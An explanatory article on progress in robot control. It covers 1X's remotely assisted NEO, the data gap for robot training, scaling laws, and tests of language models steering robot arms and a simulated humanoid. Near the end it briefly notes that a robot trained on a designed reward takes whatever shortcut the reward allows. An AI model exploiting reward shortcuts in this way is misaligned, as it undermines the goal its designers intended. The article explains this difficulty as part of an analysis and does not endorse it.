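NEO, the home humanoid from 1X, is the best-known attempt to sell a robot before it can do the work alone. It weighs 30 kg and has a soft body, so a fall does less harm. When 1X opened orders, it promised to ship the first robots to homes in 2026. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. According to The Robot Report, it should be able to open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day, and owners can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through chores it doesn't know.

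SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains how this works. The employee, whom 1X calls an expert, wears a virtual reality headset and looks through the cameras in NEO's head. The owner has to schedule the session and give the expert access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. The company promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter, although it then can't clean them. Each session also supplies training data, which is much of why 1X offers the service.

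NEO is slow even under remote control. In one of the first press tests, with a person steering it throughout, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. This suggests that better autonomy alone wouldn't be enough to make it quick.

The arrangement is also expensive to run. If an expert costs 1X $25 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription covers about 20 hours of help, with nothing left over for the robot. The business can therefore work only if most customers rarely need an expert. The key figure is hours of remote help per home per month, which 1X has good reason to publish once it is low.

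By the end of 2026, most of what 1X had promised for NEO had yet to happen. The company had opened a factory in Hayward, California, but The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that its robots were going to internal testing first. In August, OODA Loop noted that 1X hadn't said which tasks NEO would do by itself. In October, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* described the delivery dates as company plans, and in November SMARTmania was still writing about the first owners in the future tense. Understanding AI reports that families with young children can't join the company's test programme. Customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027.

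According to Popular Science, the Californian start-up Weave Robotics began shipping a home robot called Isaac to early customers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026, for $7,999 plus $450 a month. Isaac only folds laundry, and it takes most of an hour to fold a full basket.

A robot being on sale or in homes is therefore only weak evidence of its ability. A thousand NEOs in kitchens would settle a question about sales, but every chore done in an expert session would count as a failure under the sample question.

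Remote help is spreading in factories too. A human operator controls Embodied AI's robot at the start of every job, so it is useful from its first shift. The company says the robot typically learns the task within a month. After that, the operator stays on call for anything unfamiliar. This is a sensible way to install a robot, but a visitor in the first week would see a productive robot with almost no autonomy.

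### Each customer still collects data

Robotics is still far from offering one model that a company can buy and use for any job, as it can with a language model. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service to selected customers, who adapt its model to their own robots. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cycle in which the customer fine-tunes the model on its own recordings, tests it on the robot, and uses the failures to decide which demonstrations to record next.

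Physical Intelligence's partners have used its models to scoop dirt with a wheel loader, harvest strawberries, portion food, fold laundry and help feed cows. One start-up, Almond, spent four days repeating the cycle before its robot could smooth the edges of small metal parts. That is quick by the standards of factory automation, but it covers only one task on one robot and doesn't include the months of running that would reveal a bad cable.

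Understanding Robots points out that the waiting list asks applicants how many hours of teleoperation data they have collected for their task, because, unlike text, recordings of a particular machine doing a particular job may exist only at the company that wants the job done. Dyna says that its newer model, DYNA-2, needs only a few hours of local fine-tuning for a new task, so the amount of data needed is falling.

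Dream Labs, another start-up, is an exception. It offers a model that works without fine-tuning, though only on fixed robots with two arms, and sells fine-tuning to customers who want better performance. If customers began to choose the untuned version for paid work, that would be a stronger sign of generality than a new video.

Most of Physical Intelligence's early customers run the model on remote servers, and some had trouble with their network connections, a problem that a demonstration in the company's own laboratory would hardly reveal. A half-second pause that would be a little annoying in a chatbot could hurt someone when a robot is holding a pan. Sunday Robotics moved its model from servers onto the robot after finding that home Wi-Fi had become less reliable than the model.

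Physical Intelligence isn't yet charging its partners for access, according to a newsletter that Understanding Robots cites. The price customers will pay, and how many still use the service after a year, will be better evidence of paid work than the list of partners.

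## Why robot control has lagged behind language models

Chatbots became useful years before household robots, and the most common explanation is that companies could start training language models on text people had already written, while the web has no comparable supply of data from robots. Roboticists also point out that robots have different bodies, must respond within a fraction of a second, are expensive to test and mostly lack a sense of touch.

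### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, quantified the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). Citing a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, he estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that companies use to train a current vision-language model. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in that time.

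Training data for robots has to pair video with the commands that moved the motors. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, roughly as much as the 10,000 hours used to train π0. Many people and robots had collected it in less than a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years.

Reading time is an odd unit for this comparison because an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of physical work. A person can read instructions for making dumplings in a minute and then spend an hour making them. Nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, either. The estimate is still a useful measure of how far apart the two fields were in 2025.

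Goldberg rejects two shortcuts for now. Simulation works for walking and backflips, but he calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, over a third of the gap, but software can only roughly recover how a hand moves in three dimensions from flat video.

Simulation has improved since he wrote. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post by Nvidia, which makes simulation software, reports that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. But in the X2Real tests, simulated scores for precise tasks still predicted real scores poorly.

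Goldberg proposes getting robots into paid work by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as software that uses geometry to calculate which joint angles will put a hand in a given place. Engineers can test each part of such a system separately and replace it when a better one is available. The robots then record data as they work, and that data improves them and helps them learn related skills.

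His examples are the robot taxis of Waymo and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data, and the company has since used what they learned to stack packages as well.

This is good advice for a company that needs a reliable product, but it won't close the data gap quickly. Ambi's machines recorded five or six years of data per calendar year, all of it on packages. Recording 100,000 years of data in one year would take about 120,000 robots working 20 hours a day, on varied jobs that robots can't yet do. Goldberg accepts that purely learned systems will win in the end but disagrees with their advocates about when. He still argued that the data gap exists in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data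 Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

### Index, in years of video

Figure is trying to close the gap with Index, a dataset of recordings of people. Anyone can earn money by using an app to film themselves doing chores or paid work. When the company announced Index, people had downloaded the app 264,000 times and uploaded 16 million videos, for which Figure had paid $15 million, or less than a dollar each. The reported upload rate of 30 minutes of video every second is plausible, since it comes to 43,200 hours a day, or about an hour a day from each of the app's 44,000 weekly users.

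By September 2026, Index's growth rate had reached about 35 minutes of video a second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. That is 2,100 years of video per year, and at that pace Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years.

That could be far too long, because the rate isn't constant. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times its current scale and will spend more than $1 billion on data and computing within a year. If uploads grew a hundredfold, they would total 100,000 years in about six months.

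The 35-minute estimate could also be far too short. Goldberg was counting recordings that include robot commands, and a video of a person includes none. The video also doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed, and human hands differ from robot hands. The estimate is also based on uploads before Figure removes poor footage, fraud and videos too similar to ones it already has.

Researchers can recover some of the missing movement data from video. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video filmed at people's eye level. Their software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. It also estimated how the wrist moved from one moment to the next. The estimates were noisy, but they helped. When the team used only the wrist motion, the robot did badly on every task.

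This answers part of Goldberg's objection to video, since rough estimates of hand movement were good enough to learn from. The team still needed some matched data to get a robot to learn a new task from one demonstration. They recorded about 50 hours of people and four hours of robots doing similar things at similar tables. Human video is therefore useful for training robots, but nobody has established how useful each hour is.

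### Bodies, deadlines, testing and touch

Every language model can train on the same text, but a recording of one robot's joint angles can't directly train a robot with a different body. Physical Intelligence describes a similar gap between people and robots. The gap between people and robots looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025. Zheng and colleagues moved their method to a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, and training on human video raised the robot's success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks.

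Nvidia reported similar results in November 2026 for GR00T 2, a model that predicts both the robot's movements and the video that should result. According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), one robot learned to line a laboratory funnel with damp filter paper from human demonstrations alone and succeeded 65% of the time. The robot still needs some general recordings of its own body first.

Robots also have to respond faster than chatbots do. A glass that slips off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, while a chatbot can safely take ten seconds to answer. This is why Figure split Helix into layers, and even the slow layer runs seven to nine times a second, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). The small version of GR00T 2 takes 0.124 seconds per prediction on a humanoid's own computer. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per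 decision in one robot benchmark, about 150 times as long.

Even with deadlines, a robot can do a simple job quickly. Figure's chief executive said that its robots sorted packages at about the human pace, roughly three seconds each, throughout an eight-hour livestream in May 2026, with all the computing on board. Deadlines matter more when the job requires planning. GR00T 2 can work with a language model that divides a long job into steps, but Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that a robot sorting rubbish this way waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

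Testing is slow for the same reason data collection is. Under the time limits Figure set for its tests in 30 homes, testing one network could take 70 hours of robot time, plus the time people spent messing up the rooms again. A language-model company can run thousands of test questions in minutes.

Researchers therefore like to test robot models on recordings. Zheng and colleagues compared 640,000 movements predicted by their model with what people in 2,000 videos did next, without moving a robot. This saves a lot of time, but it measures how well a model predicts movements rather than how often the robot finishes the job.

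Missing touch data explains some failures. GR00T 2 doesn't process touch directly and sometimes overlooks a half-turned screw, which a person would feel at once. But Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter without sensing force, so missing touch data can't explain the whole lag. It probably matters most where camera images don't show whether an action has worked.

### Moravec's paradox

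In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at reasoning tasks such as draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement and very little time to refine abstract thought. We find the older skills easy because we don't notice the work our brains do.

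Moravec's paradox is a good warning against judging robots by human standards, but it isn't a reliable guide to which skills they will learn next. Robots can now walk, which is easy for people, and do backflips, which are hard. The paradox also doesn't indicate how long the lag will last.

A more testable version is that physical skill needs a larger model than language does. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* offers some evidence. Generalist is a start-up that trains robot models on recordings from devices that people wear or hold as they work. Its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the training data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Researchers had seen language models stall in this way at around 10 million parameters, a hundredth as many.

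The comparison is loose, because the two kinds of model learned from different kinds and amounts of data, and Generalist's chart covers one task. If the company is right, though, the deadlines become a bigger problem. Chatbot users can wait a little longer for a larger model to answer, but a robot's larger model must still run fast enough to catch a slipping plate.

### What the scaling laws predict

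A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, its training data or the computing used to train it grows. As 极客公园 explains, such formulas let language-model companies estimate what a training run will achieve before they pay for it. Several robot companies now say they have found one. The latest is Dyna Robotics. For Dyna-2, it trained models on 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours of human video and, according to gmagazine, found that the law it measured on human data also held for robot data the models hadn't trained on.

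| Project | What increased | Range | What the law predicts | What happened on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | Human video | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Error in predicting people's hand movements | Average partial-credit score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Figure, Helix 2.5 | Index video | Eightfold, in three doublings | Error in predicting the robot's next action | 56% success with Index, against about 8% without |
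| Generalist, GEN-0 | Recordings of people | Parts of a 270,000-hour collection | Error in predicting the next action, on 16 sets of tasks | Success rose with more data |
| Nvidia, GR00T 2 | Human video | None to about 403,000 hours | No law given | Average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70% |

None of these laws predicts how often a robot will succeed. EgoScale comes closest to linking the two, because the team measured both error and robot performance at all five sizes of dataset. Its formula for the error is:

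> error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and D is the amount of video. Zheng and colleagues define D in hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000 hours, and it falls by about 0.002 each time the amount of video doubles.

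The fit is nearly perfect over that range, but the trend can't continue for long. The line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, though rounding in the formula means the true point could be anywhere from 1 to 15 million. The curve has to flatten before then because people's movements are never completely predictable. At its September rate, Index takes in 3 million hours of uploads in two months. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond their data, and forecasters shouldn't either.

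The robot scores are also easy to misread because they include partial credit. When the robot had to move fruit with tongs, it got 0.4 for grasping the tongs and 0.2 each for picking up the fruit, putting it in the basket and returning the tongs. A robot that dropped the fruit every time would score 0.6 without finishing the task.

Figure trained four models on nested subsets of Index, the largest with eight times as much data as the smallest, and kept the model size and later training fixed. It used the results of the first three to predict the error of the fourth, and missed by 0.54% of the total fall in error. The prediction was impressively accurate, but it covered only one further doubling of the data. The success rates compare pretraining on Index with no pretraining, so they don't show how much each doubling adds.

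Generalist uses a different formula:

> error = (D₀ / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data, and the company estimates D₀ and α from its results. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. The formula predicts that the error keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A logarithm and a power law can both fit results well over a twentyfold range of data, then give very different predictions for the next thousandfold increase.

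Generalist tested success on real robots in blind tests. More pretraining helped when the robot had only 5.6 hours of recordings for the task. The best success rates, up to 99%, also required the full set of more than 550 hours of task recordings.

Generalist's next model needed far less robot data per task. *GEN-1* reports average success of 99% with about an hour of data, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a network without pretraining. The averages match those for three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. These results are better evidence of progress than of a scaling law, because the pretraining data only roughly doubled, to more than half a million hours, while Generalist also changed its training methods and added reinforcement learning. The company also says that not every task it tried reached these rates.

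Nvidia's results show another way to overstate what a model can do. GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts at 50 tasks its robot hadn't practised, and in 95% after five demonstrations of each. But Infobae notes that Nvidia had chosen those tasks from ones where the model exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, so the 95% is its success rate on tasks that suit it. The rise from 40% is more informative because it shows how much five short demonstrations can add on such tasks.

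### Whether robots will follow the language-model curve

Generalist compares GEN-0 and GEN-1 with OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 was good enough to sell for a few jobs, such as writing advertisements. On this view, each larger robot model will master a harder set of tasks. The growth in data supports the comparison. The largest dataset in Goldberg's article held about one year of recordings in August 2025. Three months later Generalist had 31 years of human recordings, and by April 2026 it had more than 57. Dyna-2 trained on about 114 years.

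The newest models also need less training for each new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that watches a single demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, and attempts the task without further training. GPT-3 became famous for learning from examples in this way. GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Generalist had been training GEN-1.5 for more than eight months, and the model's error was still falling.

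But these were short, simple tasks, such as opening a jar. If a chore took ten such steps and the robot managed each 83% of the time without retrying, it would finish the chore about 16% of the time. Language models could be useful at that stage because people read their answers and threw away the bad ones. Trying again doesn't repair a glass the robot has broken, so a robot has to be much more reliable before anyone will pay for it. Generalist itself warns that improvised movements can be a liability as well as a strength.

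Critics of the method also doubt that more of the same data will fix the remaining failures. According to 极客公园, they think models trained to imitate may repeat a failed movement when something unfamiliar happens, because the models haven't learned why it failed. If so, success rates could stall even while prediction error keeps falling. Reinforcement learning got Lei and colleagues' towel robot past that point at one table, and GEN-1 used it too, so robots may keep improving even if the critics are right about imitation.

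On balance, the data shortage is the best-supported explanation for the lag, and it is shrinking much faster than Goldberg's calculation suggested. More human video will probably keep improving robots' performance in unfamiliar places, but it is much less certain how soon that will produce 90% success on whole chores. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to new computing capacity, but the first of it will not come online until the second half of 2027, at most 18 months before the sample question's deadline.

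Figure could help a great deal by running its four existing models, each trained on a different amount of Index, through the same 420 trials in the 30 homes. This would take up to 280 hours of robot time in total, and Figure could then publish a curve of chores completed instead of prediction error.

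## Language models that control robots directly

Figure, Generalist and Dyna train their models on recordings of movement, and the supply of recordings limits how fast those models improve. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI, turned out to be able to control a robot arm too. Using camera images of a table, it could put a block in a bowl.

Language models had worked with robots before, mostly as planners. Understanding Robots traces the idea to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A SayCan robot had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge or going to the kitchen, and separate software carried out each one. When somebody gave an instruction, the system scored every skill on the list:

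> score = chance that the skill is a useful next step × chance that the skill will work from here

The language model scored how useful each skill would be, and a network trained on the robot's own attempts scored how feasible it was. The robot multiplied the two scores and chose the skill with the highest result. Suppose someone has spilled a drink. Picking up a sponge might get 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.2 for feasibility, because there is no sponge in sight, which gives 0.12. Going to the kitchen might get 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.27, so the robot would go to the kitchen and then score the list again. The language model never output a movement, and a plan could include wringing out a cloth only if someone had given the robot that skill.

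A year later, Google's RT-2 generated a robot's movements directly. It was the first vision-language-action model, made by training a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot and output one to three commands a second, which is too slow for much delicate work. Later developers built smaller models. Physical Intelligence's π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, but a model that small is worse than the largest language models at planning and handling unfamiliar situations.

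Astra has the opposite strengths. OpenAI presented it as a model for computer work, such as filling in forms and testing software. Within about a week of its release on 3 September, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm and a set of brushes. Other people posted videos of it slicing cucumbers and moving blocks. Because the videos were selected, they show only that Astra could do these tasks at least once.

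### One control cycle

A test by Robocurve, a start-up that evaluates AI models on real robots, gives the clearest account of how a language model controls a robot directly. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists Robocurve as the maker of Inspect Robots, an open-source testing framework. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes the test's set-up as two robot arms at a table, with an instruction to put a red block in a bowl.

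At the start of each cycle, the harness (the software that connects the language model to the robot) takes one picture from above the table and one from each wrist. It sends these to Astra with the arms' current state. Astra returns seven numbers for each arm. Three set the gripper's target position, three set its target angles, and the last sets how far it opens or closes. Ordinary software then moves the joints, and the cycle repeats.

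The ordinary software uses inverse kinematics, which means working backwards from where the hand should be to the joint angles that put it there. For a flat arm with two segments of lengths a and b, and a target at distance d from the shoulder, the elbow's bend θ follows from:

> cos θ = (d² − a² − b²) ÷ (2ab)

If both segments are 30 cm long and the target is 40 cm away, cos θ is −200/1,800, or −0.11, so the elbow bends 96° from straight. Moving the target 1 cm further out changes that to 94°. A real arm has more joints and more equations, but solving them doesn't require training a model.

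This division of labour also works across robots with different bodies, because a position in space is the same for any arm that can reach it. Astra therefore needs no recordings from a particular arm, as long as somebody has connected that arm's inverse kinematics.

In Robocurve's test, a person set the goal and the language model chose the movements. The robot arms stood on a table, so they didn't have to balance. If such a robot pauses for a long time and then makes a small, sensible movement, a language model may well be controlling it.

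### The block and the puzzle piece

Astra put the block in the bowl in 19 of 20 trials, but fit a round puzzle piece into its matching recess in only 2 of 20. The plausible long-run success rates are 76% to 99% for the block and 3% to 30% for the puzzle piece, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to luck.

According to Huxiu, many of the puzzle failures were near misses. Astra found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it close to the recess, but couldn't get it in. An error of a few millimetres doesn't matter when placing an object in a bowl, but it can keep a piece out of a tight recess, and the arm's own errors are about that large. Physical Intelligence has used reinforcement learning on physical robots for this kind of task.

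The same block test gives some idea of how quickly language models improved. Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time, and Huxiu reports that its successor, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts (40%). These models came out within a few months of each other, and Astra reached 95% in September.

Anthropic had also tested its own and other companies' models in simulation. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO, a well-known set of simulated kitchen tasks for a single arm, such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received pictures and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but never the objects' coordinates. In July the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts, and several models never succeeded. MolmoAct, a specialised robot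 model, scored 86%, according to Understanding Robots.

Half a year earlier, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) had reported 84.9% on LIBERO with an unmodified Claude agent. That agent had access to the simulator's exact state, so it did not have to locate objects in images. It could also revise its approach, much as a programmer debugs code. A newer model given only images did far worse, so the older agent's advantage came from its set-up. A robot in a real kitchen does not receive exact coordinates, and a forecaster who sees "85% on LIBERO" should check what information the robot received.

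### Three jobs for the same model

A language model can also write an ordinary control program, or choose among ready-made movements as in SayCan. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared these uses of Astra on a real two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder one, it had to pick a named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

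First, Astra wrote a classical program that detects the objects in the camera image, builds a three-dimensional model of the scene and plans a path. One engineer did this in a couple of evenings. Toropov says it would once have taken several people months. The program succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. It was good at identifying the right object, but it failed almost every time on awkward shapes such as clamps because the code didn't account for them.

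Next, Astra chose among ready-made motions from their descriptions in words. This worked in only 25% of the scenes in the easier test.

When Astra instead steered the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 18 of the 20 harder scenes (90%), while the program it had written succeeded in 6 (30%). Even with so few scenes, the plausible ranges for the two success rates (70% to 97% and 15% to 52%) don't overlap. A system that checks new camera images after every movement can deal with a clamp that no programmer anticipated. Each attempt cost about $5.

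The test was small, with one robot in one laboratory, and it included no specialised robot model. It is good evidence that direct control beats a quickly written program when the objects vary. A program that an engineer had worked on for a month would presumably do better than 30%.

### A simulated humanoid

In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a preview of tests in which language models controlled physical robot arms in its laboratory. A month later it moved to a robot that is harder to control. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes nine models controlling a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced.

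Each model attempted ten tasks. For each task, it had five practice attempts in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, so it could not memorise the answers during practice.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, came first with a score of 71.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Scores include partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded completely in 61 of its 100 attempts and averaged about 26 points on the other 39.

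Its successes were also concentrated in a few tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal without disturbing any packages. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. In the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 trials.

The nine models did badly at housework. Together they put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. The usual problem was grasping. Laurente-Ticong points out in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every robot that got a box onto a shelf pressed it between its palms, without closing its fingers around it. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, though the instructions said it was fragile.

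Some of these failures may come from the simulation, since fingers and cloth are hard to simulate accurately. But the sample question includes both loading a dishwasher and handling laundry, and a reader could easily take a score of 71 to mean that these models were close to being able to do such tasks.

The practice attempts also make it unclear what the question's ban on collecting training data in the test homes covers. If a language model writes a page of notes after trying a particular dishwasher five times, its weights haven't changed, but the robot has learned something about that dishwasher. Such notes should probably count as training data, because the question is meant to find out how a robot does in a place where it has not practised.

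### What a better harness does

Robocurve also tested how much of Astra's performance depends on the harness. In one experiment, physical arms had to stand three bottles upright. The researchers kept the same limit on model calls and changed only the controls.

| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model, per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

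If the two sets of controls were equally good, a difference in successes this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the improvement in reliability is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The savings in time and money are much too large to be due to chance.

A larger test gave a similar result. Robocurve tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the six easiest tasks in RoboDojo, an academic robotics benchmark. Astra scored 66% with one harness and 97% with another, over 120 trials with each. These figures include partial credit, and because the tasks were the easiest in the benchmark, the scores are little evidence of how Astra would do on hard ones.

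Two changes probably explain most of the improvement in the bottle experiment. First, the team used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to develop new tools that let Astra adjust the speed of the arms. A tool saves the model from working out the same thing again at every step.

Second, the model could send several movements in one turn. Suppose a task takes 40 small movements and each call to the model takes 18 seconds. The robot would wait 12 minutes in total if each call sent one movement, but only 2.4 minutes if each call sent five, because the task would then need eight calls.

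Taking fewer turns can reduce cost more than time, because a language model normally processes the whole conversation again at each call, including earlier pictures. If every turn adds the same amount, 40 turns require 1 + 2 + … + 40, or 820, units of processing, and eight turns require 36. The saving is smaller in practice because providers charge less for material the model has processed before, but the repeated processing is probably why the bottle task became 13 times cheaper and only four times faster.

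Sending several movements at once makes the robot slower to react, just as long action chunks do in learned policies. This matters little for bottles on a table, where nothing moves unless the robot moves it.

A language model's low score on a robot may therefore reflect its harness more than the model itself, and the score can rise by 30 points without a new model. The harness can also make a model look better than it is. If its makers improve the tools using the same tasks they later report, some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks, much as Cowling's best recipe did worse when tested again. Artificial Analysis partly guards against this by using separate scenes for practice and scoring.

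A harness can also hand the difficult movements to a robot model. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a vision-language-action model, accepting or rejecting the movements it proposed. On tasks the robot model could already do, the combination did worse than the robot model alone, though the strongest supervisors nearly closed the gap. Those supervisors also helped on tasks the robot model could not do by itself. In Hickok's tests, a language model that left the grasping to Galaxea 0.5 did better on the real arm than Galaxea 0.5 alone. That difference is small enough to be luck, but both results suggest that language models are becoming useful in this role.

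### The price of a trial

Specialised models are far cheaper to run than language models. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces Dream-1, a world action model, meaning a robot model that also predicts how the scene will change as the robot moves. Dream Labs says Dream-1 can control two-armed robots it has never been trained on, at prices starting from $3 an hour. A trial with a language model in direct control cost $9.46 and took 6 minutes, while a trial with Dream-1 cost $0.15 and took 1.4 minutes.

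That is about $95 per hour of operation for the language model and a little over $6 for Dream-1. The language model alone costs well over the roughly $58 that a Figure 03 might cost for each human hour of work at a quarter of human speed, and the price of the robot would be extra.

These costs are per trial, so success rates also matter. If a robot can try again after a failure, the average cost of a success is the cost of a trial divided by the success rate. Even if the language model never failed, Dream-1 would be cheaper per success as long as it succeeded more than 1.6% of the time. The language model makes sense only for tasks that the specialised model can't do at all, or where a failure would break something.

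Prices for language models have often fallen quickly, and the bottle experiment shows how much waste there was in the early harnesses. The sample question sets no limit on cost, and 200 trials at $12.72 each would cost about $2,500, a small expense for a company with a robot worth showing. Time is a bigger obstacle. A person can stand three bottles upright in perhaps ten seconds, so four minutes is about 24 times as long, and the question allows only four times as long as a person takes.

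### Why a pause of seconds matters

Objects can move while the model computes its response, so the robot acts on an outdated picture. If the model takes t seconds to respond and an object moves at speed v, the object will be v × t away from where the picture showed it. To grasp a glass with 1 cm to spare on each side, a robot needs v × t to be less than 1 cm. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision in one robot benchmark, so the glass would have to move slower than about half a millimetre a second. With a response time of a tenth of a second, the glass could move at up to about 10 cm a second.

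Anything that falls, rolls, pours or slips breaks this condition. A policy that responds in a tenth of a second can tighten its grip on a slipping glass several times before the glass would hit the floor, but a model that needs several seconds won't get its next picture until after the glass has broken.

Berman and colleagues calculated that controlling a walking robot's joints in real time would take about 83 decisions a second. Language models without extended reasoning made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would have to be 200 to 400 times as fast. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model was computing, which measures the quality of its decisions without a time limit. Huxiu describes an informal experiment that also paused the simulation, in which Astra set the joint targets of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times per simulated second. Producing about five seconds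 of walking took 250 calls to the model.

In June, Anthropic reported that a Claude model could quickly program a real robot dog but struggled to make it nudge a beach ball back to where it started. People steering the same robot by hand could do this after some practice. The ball drifts off course with every touch, and whoever is steering has to notice and correct it immediately because the action can't be paused.

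Slowness is much less of a problem for arms that are fixed to a table, because most objects on a table stay where they are and the arm doesn't fall over while it waits. Laundry, loose items and an empty dishwasher also stay put, so slowness mostly just makes these jobs take longer. But they can take far longer. Understanding Robots reports a trial in which Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to uncover a bowl and put a block in it, a task that took a specialised model seven seconds.

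### The language model as engineer

In the second route, the language model's pauses matter less because it works before the robot starts. It builds or improves a fast controller, which then runs on the robot without the language model. The model can spend an hour on a problem, and the robot still reacts in milliseconds.

In one version, described in *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, a coding agent writes an ordinary control program, runs it in simulation, studies the failures and revises it over many rounds. The finished program succeeded in 490 of 700 simulated trials (70%) without calling a language model while the robot was moving. When the same agent had to write the program in one go, it succeeded in 210 (30%), no matter how long it worked on it. On LIBERO-PRO, a different set of tasks, the method's success rate was 45%. Repeated testing accounted for most of the improvement, and it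 is quick and easy only in simulation.

Nvidia's *ENPIRE* does something similar with real robots. The system puts the objects back in a random starting position after each trial, checks that it has done so, and judges success from two cameras. Coding agents can then run trials, inspect the failures and rewrite the policy without a person resetting the table. The tasks include inserting a pin, fastening a zip tie and fitting a graphics card into its slot, the kind of precise work that Astra did badly when it steered the arms itself. This could remove much of the human labour that made RL-100's towel training expensive, though being able to put a zip tie back doesn't mean a machine can crumple a towel, refill a juicer or clean up a broken glass.

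In Cléo, from December 2026, the language model builds the simulations itself and trains a fast policy in them. Someone teaching a robot a new task would then not need hundreds of demonstrations or a team to build a virtual kitchen. There were signs in September that this might work. According to Huxiu, Lingxiao Guo gave Astra video and movement data from a real robot, and Astra calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene and estimated the objects' physical properties. The recorded movements could be replayed in the resulting simulation.

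Earlier models were not very good at training controllers. Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours, a graphics processor and freedom to design the practice environment and the reward. Nearly all of the models did worse on simple control problems when they trained a controller than when they wrote one in code. Designing a reward is difficult because a robot will take whatever shortcut the reward allows, and the models had to choose the environment and the network at the same time. These tests predate Astra, and the newer models tested were already better at training than the older ones.

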